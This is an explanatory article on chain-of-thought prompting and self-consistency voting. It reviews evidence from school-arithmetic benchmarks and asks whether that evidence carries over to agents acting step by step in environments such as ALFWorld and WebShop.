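# Chain-of-thought and self-consistency: strong evidence on fixed questions, thin evidence for agents that act step by step

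## The two methods, and the difference between answering a question and acting in a changing situation

Chain-of-thought and self-consistency are two techniques for getting more reliable answers from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. In chain-of-thought, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. In self-consistency, the model works through the same question several times, and its most common answer becomes the final one. Researchers at Google published both techniques in 2022, and neither requires retraining the model. The techniques' best-known successes were on school arithmetic, where the question contains everything needed to solve it. Many language models now browse websites, edit code and operate software, taking one action at a time, with the result of each action feeding into the next. Results from arithmetic cannot establish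 whether the two techniques help with these tasks too.

### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of text, often a whole word, from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000 entries. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then adds one token to the end. It repeats this until it produces an end marker or reaches its length limit. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after the words "The study found that", might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and less to each of thousands of other tokens.

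The program has to pick one of these tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "participants", so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how often it picks less probable tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling, so "participants" goes from 1.3 times as likely as "women" to 1.8 times. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a temperature near zero reproduces greedy decoding, while a very high one makes all tokens almost equally likely.

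Chain-of-thought relies on each token becoming part of the input for the next, so a model can use an intermediate result it has written down. Self-consistency also relies on random sampling, so a second try can take a different path from the first.

### Chain-of-thought, prompted and built in

In the original form of chain-of-thought prompting, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a handful of solved problems before each new question and wrote out the steps of every solution. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The solution explains that the cans hold 6 balls in total and that 5 + 6 = 11. The new question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only final answers. When they included the steps, it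 wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. Their version calls the model twice. The first call produces the reasoning trace, and the second feeds the trace back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" for the model to complete with a number. Researchers call prompts with worked examples "few-shot" and prompts without them "zero-shot".

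To measure what the trace contributes, an experimenter must run the same model on the same questions with and without it. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) prompt the model twice for each question, once for an immediate answer and once for reasoning. A small program then extracts the answer from each response. The researchers also note that the reasoning prompt uses more computation, and that a fair test would give both prompts the same amount.

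Today's leading models need no such prompting. A reasoning model, or "thinking model", has learned during training to write a long trace before it answers, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful outputs. DeepSeek-R1, described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is a prominent example. The UK AI Security Institute's documentation page *Reasoning* lists GPT-5, Claude 4 and 5, and Gemini 3 and 4 as reasoning models. Users often cannot switch the reasoning off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets reasoning effort to "none". According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, trying to disable thinking in those models returns an error, and Google Cloud's *Thinking* documentation lists Gemini 3.1 Pro as another model whose thinking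 cannot be turned off.

Even when reasoning is "always on", Claude may skip the trace on any given request, at every effort level, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking* guide. When the model uses tools, most of the reasoning typically comes right after the user's message, and later requests that only process a tool's output may have none. This complicates research on agents, because a strong model may offer no clean "without reasoning" condition, and its "with reasoning" condition may include steps without any. Some smaller open models avoid this problem. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) uses Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, in which reasoning can be turned on and off without changing the weights.

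### Self-consistency as a vote

Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, so each question got a single trace. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced it with many. They prompted the model for chain-of-thought as before, but sampled m outputs at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. In their main experiments m was 40. Each output is a pair (rᵢ, aᵢ), a reasoning trace and the answer at the end of it. The method ignores the traces once it has the answers, and returns

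answer = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), for i = 1, …, m

The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals one when sample i gave the answer a, and zero otherwise. The sum counts the votes for a, and "argmax" picks the answer with the most votes. If five samples on the apple problem gave 9, 27, 9, 9 and 29, self-consistency would return 9.

Self-consistency rests on a hypothesis by Wang and colleagues that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. Suppose the likeliest single trace has a probability of 20% and ends in a wrong answer, while five different sound traces have 10% each and all end in the right one. Greedy decoding may well follow the wrong trace, but a vote over many samples will almost certainly find the right answer, because half of all samples reach it. If the model's most frequent answer is wrong, however, extra samples only make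 that answer more certain to win the vote.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the text, adjusted for length. Agreement between samples was the useful signal, and the weighting hardly changed accuracy because the probabilities were about the same for correct and incorrect outputs.

Voting requires answers from a fixed set, because a program can easily check whether two numbers or two multiple-choice letters match, but two essays will never match word for word. Wang and colleagues thought voting could extend to free text, given a good measure of whether two texts agree, but they did not build one.

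### The agent loop, and a journey by train

An agent is a language model inside a loop. It receives an observation, chooses an action, and receives the next observation. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, an early system that mixed reasoning with actions, write the input at step t as a context:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here each o is an observation and each a is an action. The full sequence, from the start of an attempt to its end, is called a trajectory. An agent can easily use chain-of-thought by writing a trace before any action, which lengthens the context but doesn't change the environment. The context also contains the agent's past actions, so a poor action at step 3 becomes part of the problem at step 4, unlike on a page of separate sums, where a mistake in one doesn't change the next.

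Suppose a traveller wants to reach a seaside town by noon and has a printed timetable showing every departure and connection. The traveller can work out a route, do it again from scratch five times and compare the results, and the timetable will not change. This is offline reasoning, where all the information is available at the start and nothing changes during the work. The next morning the traveller sets out, and the trains are running late. The task is now online decision-making, which differs from the planning in four ways.

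Actions now change the state, so each decision affects the next. For example, boarding the 9:10 takes the traveller to another station with different trains to choose from.

The traveller can get some of the information only by acting. The timetable doesn't give today's platform at the junction, so the traveller can't work it out at home and has to go there and look at the board.

The world also changes on its own. Delays grow and connections leave while the traveller is still weighing the options. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, call an environment dynamic if it keeps changing while the agent reasons and static if it pauses, and they observe that most tests of agents assume it pauses. According to *System-One RSI* (2026), when a model reasons slowly in a dynamic environment, its observation can become outdated, or the chance to act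 can pass before the model has finished identifying it. In a milder case, Mouseli and Moayedi's agent sorts files while a background job locks and unlocks some of them, but the job runs only between the agent's commands and never while the agent is reasoning.

Finally, some mistakes can't be undone. Once the doors close on an express that doesn't stop at the junction, the traveller can't get off there. Wen and colleagues give an example from the video game Snake, in which an agent moves toward the nearest food and can then no longer avoid crashing three steps later. Mouseli and Moayedi don't count a run as a strict success if the agent touches a locked file even once, whatever it does afterwards.

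A task counts as online if the agent's actions change the situation or reveal information needed for later choices. An online task is harder when the situation also changes on its own or when mistakes can't be undone, but a task can be online without either condition.

### Borderline cases

Real tasks often have some of the four properties and lack others.

| Task | Actions change the state | Information comes only by acting | World changes on its own | Mistakes are permanent |
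|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning from a timetable | No | No | No | No |
| Travelling amid delays | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Chess puzzle | No | No | No | No |
| Question answered by searching an encyclopedia | No | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Code revised after running tests | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Not in a sandbox |

A chess puzzle is offline, although it resembles a decision task because its answer is a series of moves. The whole position is on the page, and the solver works out the opponent's best replies without playing any moves. In a live game, a player learns the opponent's actual reply only after moving, can't take the move back, and may be playing against a clock.

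Searching an encyclopedia counts as online only because the model has to search to learn anything new. Yao and colleagues gave a model a question and a simple connection to Wikipedia. The model could search for a page and see its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, or submit an answer. Wikipedia stayed the same however often the model searched, so a useless query did no lasting damage, but it could throw the model's reasoning off course. Searches that turned up nothing useful accounted for 23% of the failures that Yao and colleagues examined by hand. The task also ends in a short answer that a program can compare with others. Of the online cases in the table, it is the closest to an arithmetic question.

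An agent that revises code after running tests is closer to acting in a changing situation. Each edit changes the files, and only a test run shows whether the edit worked. However, the files mostly stay the same while the model reasons, and version control can restore an earlier version. If the agent is instead working on a company's live database, one wrong command may permanently delete records.

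### Other meanings of "offline" and "online"

Machine learning also uses "offline" and "online" to describe how a model is trained. In offline reinforcement learning, the model learns from a fixed collection of past attempts. In online reinforcement learning, it keeps producing new attempts during training and learns from the rewards they earn. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) argues for training mathematical reasoning offline instead of with the more common online methods. Because the terms have these two meanings, a developer can use online reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics problems that are offline in the sense used here.

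Online learning theory studies learners that repeatedly make a prediction, receive feedback and update themselves, and how far their total losses exceed those of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. *OLIVIA* (2026) applies such updating to agents, adjusting how they choose actions after each step's feedback while the language model stays frozen. Many agents make online decisions without such updating. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) uses another pair of terms, "offline planning" for training that builds long-range planning into a model's parameters and "online planning" for weighing and revising decisions during the task.

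### Three places to take a vote

Wang and colleagues use voting to choose a final answer. With an agent, voting can also be used to choose individual actions or whole attempts. In action-level voting, the program pauses at step t, samples m candidates for the next action from the same context cₜ, and executes only the most common one. In attempt-level voting, the agent runs the whole task m times from the same starting point, and the program chooses among the finished results by agreement.

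For a task of 20 steps with one model call per step, ten-way voting takes 200 calls at either the action level or the attempt level. Action-level voting carries out only 20 actions, but the situation must hold still while the votes are collected. Attempt-level voting carries out 200 actions and needs ten copies of the starting situation or a reliable way to reset it. *System-One RSI* warns, in connection with training, that live environments may allow neither.

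The fixed-answer condition applies in both cases. Votes are easy to count when the agent picks one button from a list. When it writes a search query or a piece of code, two samples can do the same job in different words, so someone has to decide what counts as the same. Even with a clear list, a vote on actions can go wrong because several equally good actions may split the vote, which rarely happens in arithmetic. For example, a route that misses the last connection wins with four votes if the coastal line and an equally fast inland line get three each.

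## School arithmetic: where both methods showed their largest gains

Both methods had their most striking early results on GSM8K, a 2021 set of school word problems. A typical problem takes several steps of simple arithmetic and has a single number as its answer, so a program can easily grade answers and count votes. The 2022 scores look low today, but they are still the best-known evidence for both methods, and the reasons behind them suggest where else the methods should work.

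### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues put the same eight worked examples before every GSM8K question. They tested models from five families, with 350 million to 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

The largest model, Google's PaLM 540B, answered 17.9% of problems correctly with answer-only examples and 56.9% with worked examples. The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that researchers had trained on thousands of similar problems and paired with a second model to check its solutions. Without that training, GPT-3 175B improved from 15.6% to 46.9% with worked examples.

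Chain-of-thought prompting did not help small models. PaLM 8B fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and the three smaller versions of GPT-3 also scored lower, because their traces were fluent but made no sense. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for improvement at around 100 billion parameters, although PaLM 62B improved from 9.6% to 29.9%.

The gain also depended on how many steps a problem required. On one-step problems, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with both standard and chain-of-thought prompts. On MultiArith, a set of problems with several steps, chain-of-thought prompting raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. The difference is partly because a model that already scores 94% has little room to improve.

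To find out why the traces helped, Wei and colleagues tried altered prompts on LaMDA 137B, another Google model. It scored 6.5% with answers alone and 14.3% with full traces. When it wrote only an equation before the answer, it scored 5.4%. When it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation, it scored 6.4%, so extra tokens alone were not enough. When the reasoning came after the answer, it scored 6.1%, which counts against the idea that the worked examples merely remind the model of relevant knowledge.

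The researchers also read 100 of LaMDA's traces. Of the 50 that ended in the right answer, 48 were sound and two reached it by chance. Of the 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 23 had only a minor fault, such as a calculation slip or one missing step, and 27 had a serious misunderstanding.

In the SayCan test, a user asks a robot for something, such as a snack that isn't a fruit, and the model writes a plan: find an energy bar, pick it up, find the user, hand it over. Chain-of-thought traces raised PaLM 540B's score from 80.8% to 91.7% on 120 such requests. The test resembles an agent's task, but the model wrote each whole plan in one go, without feedback on whether, for example, the kitchen had an energy bar. The result therefore doesn't show how the model would cope once the robot started moving.

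### Forty traces and a vote

Wang and colleagues kept the same worked examples, chose each answer by a vote over 40 traces, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent. The first two columns of scores come from Wei and colleagues. The last two come from Wang and colleagues, who reran the single-trace condition and got slightly different numbers.

| Model | Answer only | One trace | One trace, second run | Vote over 40 traces |
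|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 19.7 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 78.0 |

Voting added 17.9 points for both PaLM and Codex. The gains were smaller on commonsense questions. PaLM's score rose from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA, from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, and from 85.2% to 88.7% on the harder part of ARC, a science quiz.

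One GSM8K problem shows how a majority vote can correct a wrong answer. Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM calculated 60 − 20 = 40 and left out the second stop. One sampled trace subtracted both distances from the total to get 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at 60 − 15 = 45 miles, then calculated the gap as 45 − 20 = 25. If a third sample repeated the greedy mistake and answered 40, the vote would be two to one for 25, the correct answer.

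The two correct traces used different methods and both reached 25, while leaving out the second stop gives 40 and leaving out the first gives 45.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a vote over any 40 answers would work as well as a vote over 40 sampled ones. They put the worked examples in LaMDA's prompt in 40 different orders, generated one greedy answer for each order and took a majority vote. This scored 19.2% on GSM8K, compared with 17.1% for a single greedy answer and 27.7% for 40 sampled answers, so most of the gain came from the variety that sampling produces. Five or ten samples were usually enough to get most of the improvement from sampling. The model was also more often right on questions where more of its samples agreed.

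Voting improved accuracy on some tasks where a single trace reduced it. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% when it answered immediately, 81.0% with one trace and 88.4% with a vote over 40 traces. The comparison favors voting, because 40 traces use far more computation than one immediate answer.

### Why written steps help

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, using only the output of the layers below it. A transformer can therefore do many operations in parallel when producing a token, but its number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence.

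Some problems need a long series of operations. For example, a problem might describe five cups in a row, with a ball under one of them, and give a long list of instructions for rearranging the cups. The effect of each instruction depends on where the earlier ones left the ball. A model that must answer immediately has to work through the whole list with its fixed stack of layers. If it can write down the arrangement after each instruction, it only has to handle one instruction at a time, because it can read the latest arrangement from the text.

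Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of this intuition in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They describe problems by the circuits that can solve them, where a circuit is a network of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a small class that fixed-depth circuits can solve. With T written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided its internal representation of each token grows slowly with the length of the input.

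They then trained transformers on four tasks. The first, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, splits easily into parallel parts, and a single layer could do its simplest form even without a trace. The others were rearrangements like the cups, repeated squaring, and working out the output of a circuit. On these, transformers needed only a few layers with traces, but without them they needed a great many or failed.

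The length of the trace matters as well. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write t(n) for the number of tokens that a model may write before answering a question of length n, and CoT(t(n)) for the set of problems it can then solve. They prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left side means the model can imitate about t(n) steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t(n) tokens. The right side means the model can't solve anything that needs more memory than t(n) + log n, up to a constant factor. If the trace grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, it adds very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where it would help. If it grows in proportion to that length, the model can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states,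 such as the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial in n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters, not whether training finds those parameters. Some also depend on unproved conjectures in complexity theory, and Merrill and Sabharwal's left-hand result assumes slight changes to the usual design. Still, the theorems fit the 2022 experiments well. One-step problems barely benefit from a trace because there is no series of operations to carry out. A row of dots gives the model more tokens, but every dot is the same, so none can carry an intermediate result forward.

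According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models can still reach correct answers when the reasoning in the worked examples is invalid, as long as the prompt keeps a coherent structure. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns the steps that the model writes for its own question. The examples may do little more than get the model to write those steps.

A trace helps an agent work out what follows from the text it already has, but the trace can't supply information the agent can get only by acting. Each written step can also be wrong, and mistakes can build up over a long task.

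### Why votes help, and when they hurt

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote among five samples is right when at least three of them are:

P(correct) = Σₖ C(5, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ, for k = 3, 4, 5

Here C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose which k samples are right. If p is 60%, the three terms are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the vote is right 68% of the time. If p is 40%, the vote is right only 32% of the time. More samples widen the gap, and with 101 samples the vote is right about 98% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second.

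Voting tolerates more errors in arithmetic because a problem has many possible wrong answers. The right answer only has to be the modal answer, the one the model produces most often. If the right number has a probability of 30% and no wrong one has more than 10%, a vote over many samples will almost certainly be right, even though most of the samples are wrong.

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model produces it, so accuracy on the whole test approaches the share of questions for which the model's most probable answer is right. With 40 samples, PaLM's most common answer was wrong on about a quarter of GSM8K questions. The gains had mostly levelled off well before 40 samples, so hundreds more would have changed little.

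An average can hide this limit. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on every question of a two-answer test. Taking the majority of five votes raises its accuracy to 68%, and many more votes bring it close to 100%. Another model also averages 60%, but it is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Five votes raise its accuracy to 99% on the first half but lower it to 16% on the second, so its average falls to 58%. With unlimited votes, its average would fall to 50%. The second model's errors are correlated, so if one sample on a question is wrong, the next is more likely to be wrong too. Voting corrects occasional slips, such as a dropped digit, but not a misreading that the model makes nearly every time.

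Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, measured the limit of voting directly. They collected eight reasoning traces per problem from models of mixed ability, using problems from ten mathematics and science tests, and sorted the sets by how many traces were correct. Voting necessarily scored zero on sets with no correct traces. It scored between 16% and 30%, depending on the test, on a group of sets where correct traces were in the minority or, in some cases, absent. These sets are deliberately hard, so the figures don't show how often voting fails in ordinary use.

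Voting can only select an answer that the model has already given. Wu and colleagues tried to get around this limit by briefly training a small add-on to the model on all eight traces before it answered again. With Qwen3-4B, this method solved between 22.5% and 69.5% of the problems for which all eight traces were wrong, depending on the test. They conclude that wrong traces contain useful partial work that voting discards. They may be right, but the same model did 4.5 points better on average when it reasoned at length from scratch instead.

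### Beyond arithmetic

Sprague and colleagues reviewed 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with immediate answers, in a total of 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking a coin through several flips, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.1% with immediate answers and 56.8% with chain-of-thought.

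Papers can differ in their prompts and choice of tests, so the researchers also ran their own comparison with 14 models and 20 sets of questions. The results were much the same.

| Type of question | Immediate answer (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Informal reasoning about a text or situation | 58.3 | 60.3 |
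| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

Even the gain on knowledge questions came partly from mathematics. On MMLU, a broad exam with subjects from law to physics, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

Sprague and colleagues also separated turning a problem into a formal plan, such as a set of equations, from carrying out the plan. Traces helped mainly with carrying out the plan, which fits the theory about serial computation, but an ordinary solver program did that part even better. So a model that can run code often has a better option for the kind of work where chain-of-thought helps most.

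The survey's appendix lists 14 categories of task, none of them interactive. The closest are spatial and temporal reasoning, which includes questions about navigation, and text generation, which includes writing code. Sprague and colleagues also excluded systems with external tools and any chain-of-thought method that runs the model several times. These rules would have excluded most agents, and the second also excluded self-consistency. The results are strong evidence about single questions, but they can't show whether an agent benefits from reasoning between actions, or how many papers have tested this.

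### What the methods still add

Asking a model to write out steps helps less when it already does so unprompted. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions, asking each question 25 times under each prompt. They compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. Among reasoning models, the request for steps raised scores by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but lowered them by 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses took 20% to 80% longer. These results measure the value of the prompt but provide little evidence about the value of reasoning, because such models reason with or without the prompt.

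Models without built-in reasoning gained more, from 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, which could be chance, to 13.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their answers also became less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 points, so the extra reasoning sometimes made the model miss questions it would otherwise have got right. Voting across several answers is good at removing such occasional errors.

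The two groups have since become harder to tell apart. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) gives the example of Mathstral, a mathematics model that wrote a complete and correct step-by-step solution when given only the problem. A fixed reasoning format may hinder such a model.

Results can also vary widely within one test. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning from written descriptions, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level of difficulty and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points at the same level. At level 5, most of the open models lost between 14 and 27 points, largely because they used up their token limit on reasoning before they had finished the answer, which had to be in JSON, a strict data format. The share of valid outputs from Mistral-7B fell from 70.4% to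 7.3%. Many agents have to write their actions in a format like this, so a reasoning trace could spoil an action even when the reasoning is good.

Voting has held up better. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three open reasoning models on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond. A single greedy trace averaged 64.5%, and a vote among four sampled traces averaged 71.8%. The gain is less certain than these averages suggest, because the greedy scores come from an earlier paper and three quarters of the comparisons use small sets of competition problems. Some sets have only 15 questions, so one more correct answer adds almost 7 points. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, voting raised the score of QwQ-32B by 5.0 points and that of a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 by 1.4, but lowered that of Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus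 by 0.2.

Parascandolo and colleagues raised the average to 73.7% by giving shorter traces more weight in the vote, since long ones are more often wrong. Weighting votes by the model's own probabilities had made almost no difference in 2022, so trace length seems to carry information that those probabilities didn't.

They also return to GSM8K, testing small models without built-in reasoning on 500 of its problems. Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.8% with one greedy trace, already more than PaLM 540B scored with 40 votes, and 89.6% with ten votes. Mistral-7B gained far more, rising from 44.8% to 62.2%, while OLMo-2-7B rose only from 84.2% to 85.0%. None of the models in these experiments has more than 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much voting would help GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

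Voting also now takes a lot of computation, because reasoning models write such long traces. Sampling four traces for one competition problem, which stays the same throughout, took Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus an average of an hour on a single high-end graphics processor.

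## Household and shopping tasks: the first test of written reasoning between actions

A model solving a word problem reasons once and then answers, but an agent could stop to reason before any of its actions. Yao and colleagues built ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", to test whether this helps. They believed it was the first language-model system to combine reasoning and acting while interacting with an environment. They tried it on two sets of encyclopedia questions, a simulated household and a simulated online shop. They tested self-consistency only on the encyclopedia questions.

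### Thoughts as a kind of action

Let A be the set of actions that an environment accepts, such as "go to fridge 1". ReAct adds L, the set of all possible text, so the agent chooses from

Â = A ∪ L

When the agent chooses from L, it writes a short reasoning trace, which Yao and colleagues call a thought. A thought leaves the environment untouched and only lengthens the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

Here âₜ is the thought, which the model reads when choosing the next action.

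Yao and colleagues used PaLM 540B for their main results, with no extra training. The prompt contained one to six solved tasks, with thoughts a person had written alongside the actions. For encyclopedia questions, the examples had a thought before every action. Household tasks can take dozens of actions, so those examples had thoughts only at the most useful points, and the model decided when to write its own. A thought might split the goal into parts, note that one part was finished, or suggest where to look for a lamp.

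### One household game, with and without thoughts

The simulated household is ALFWorld, a text game with six types of task, such as heating food or examining an object under a lamp. The agent types commands to move around, open cupboards and pick things up. A home can have more than 50 locations, and the agent must go to each one to see what is there. But nothing changes while the agent reasons, and it can correct most mistakes if it has enough steps left.

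In one game, the agent had to put a clean knife on a countertop. When it could write thoughts between actions, it began by writing a plan to find a knife, clean it in the sink and put it on a countertop. It listed the likely places and checked them one by one until it found a knife at the eleventh. After picking it up, the agent wrote that it had to go to the sink. It went there, cleaned the knife and took it to a countertop.

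Without thoughts, the agent found the same knife at the second place it looked. It then tried to clean the knife in the sink while standing at a countertop, and the game replied that nothing had happened. The agent tried to pick up another knife, then went back to where it had found the first one and tried to pick that up again, although it was already holding it. It repeated this sequence until the attempt ended, never working out that it had to walk to the sink first.

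Yao and colleagues also ran the game with thoughts that could only restate the overall goal or the current step. The agent wrote that it needed to find "a clean knife", picked up the dirty one and put it on a countertop without washing it. The wording seems to have led the model to treat the knife as already clean.

### A vote on answers from memory

The encyclopedia questions came from HotpotQA and FEVER. HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. In FEVER, the model has to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to tell. The first three methods in the table had to rely on the model's memory, while the acting-only method and ReAct could search Wikipedia.

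| Method | HotpotQA, exact answers (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency, 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct if the vote was weak | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency if it found no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |

Voting raised chain-of-thought's scores by about 4 points on both collections. Adding thoughts to the searches raised scores by only about 2 points, and ReAct still scored lower on HotpotQA than chain-of-thought answering from memory.

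Chain-of-thought and ReAct failed in different ways. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the HotpotQA failures and found invented facts or reasoning in 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain-of-thought's. Some of ReAct's errors were loops in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. The researchers suspected that greedy decoding caused these loops and suggested trying beam search, which tracks several possible continuations at once.

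The best results came from combining voting with searching. In one version, the model voted first and searched only if the top answer received less than half of the votes. In the other, it searched first and voted only if it found no answer within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. With three to five samples, these combinations matched the accuracy of self-consistency with 21 samples. Agreement between samples was therefore useful for deciding whether to search.

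However, all the votes were on answers from memory. Yao and colleagues didn't run the search agent several times and compare its answers, although HotpotQA's short answers would have been easy to count.

### No vote on actions

For ALFWorld, a person wrote three solutions for each type of task. The researchers made six prompts per type, each using a different ordered pair of those solutions. They then removed the thoughts to make matching action-only prompts, and ran both versions on the same 134 games.

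The best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the games, while the best prompt without thoughts solved 45%. The six ReAct prompts averaged 57%, and even the worst solved 48%. With the restricted thoughts from the knife game, the best prompt solved 53%, so both the presence and the content of the thoughts seem to have mattered.

The breakdown by task type suggests a smaller advantage for ReAct. Averaging the best result for each of the six types gives 75% for ReAct and 64% for acting alone. These averages are higher than the overall scores, probably because they combine results from different prompts. Both methods reached 41% on tasks that involve placing two objects.

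The online shop, WebShop, has 1.18 million real products. An instruction might ask for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. The agent searches, opens product pages, picks options such as color and buys one item. An attempt counts as a success only if the item meets every requirement. On 500 instructions, the agent succeeded 30.1% of the time when it only acted and 40.0% with ReAct, a difference of about 50 successful purchases. Human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time.

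In their paper, Yao and colleagues tested self-consistency on fixed questions but did not use voting in either environment where the model had to act. In ALFWorld, every prompt used greedy decoding. Voting would have been practical there because the commands are short, the game does not advance until the agent acts, and each game can be restarted. Other researchers later tried voting in similar environments.

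### Moving and replacing the thoughts

ReAct's format soon became standard. In *Tracking the Moving Frontier* (2026), for example, the prompts require agents in ALFWorld and WebShop to reason step by step before every action.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, questioned whether the thoughts were responsible for ReAct's results. They edited the solved examples in the ALFWorld prompts without changing the games. One edit moved all of an example's thoughts into a block before the first action, so "Now I find a spraybottle" became "Once I find a spraybottle". A placebo edit replaced the thoughts with generic encouragement to take a deep breath and work step by step. A third added failed actions to the examples, to show the model what not to do. The researchers also tried examples from a different type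 of task.

The 2024 paper had no results for acting alone. The same team added them in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a longer, peer-reviewed version. The table gives the later paper's success rates in percent. Both GPT-3.5 models played 134 games, and the other two played 60.

| Model | Acting alone | ReAct | All thoughts first | Placebo thoughts | Failed actions added | Both examples from another task |
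|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 43.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 47 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 60 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 53.3 | 6.6 |

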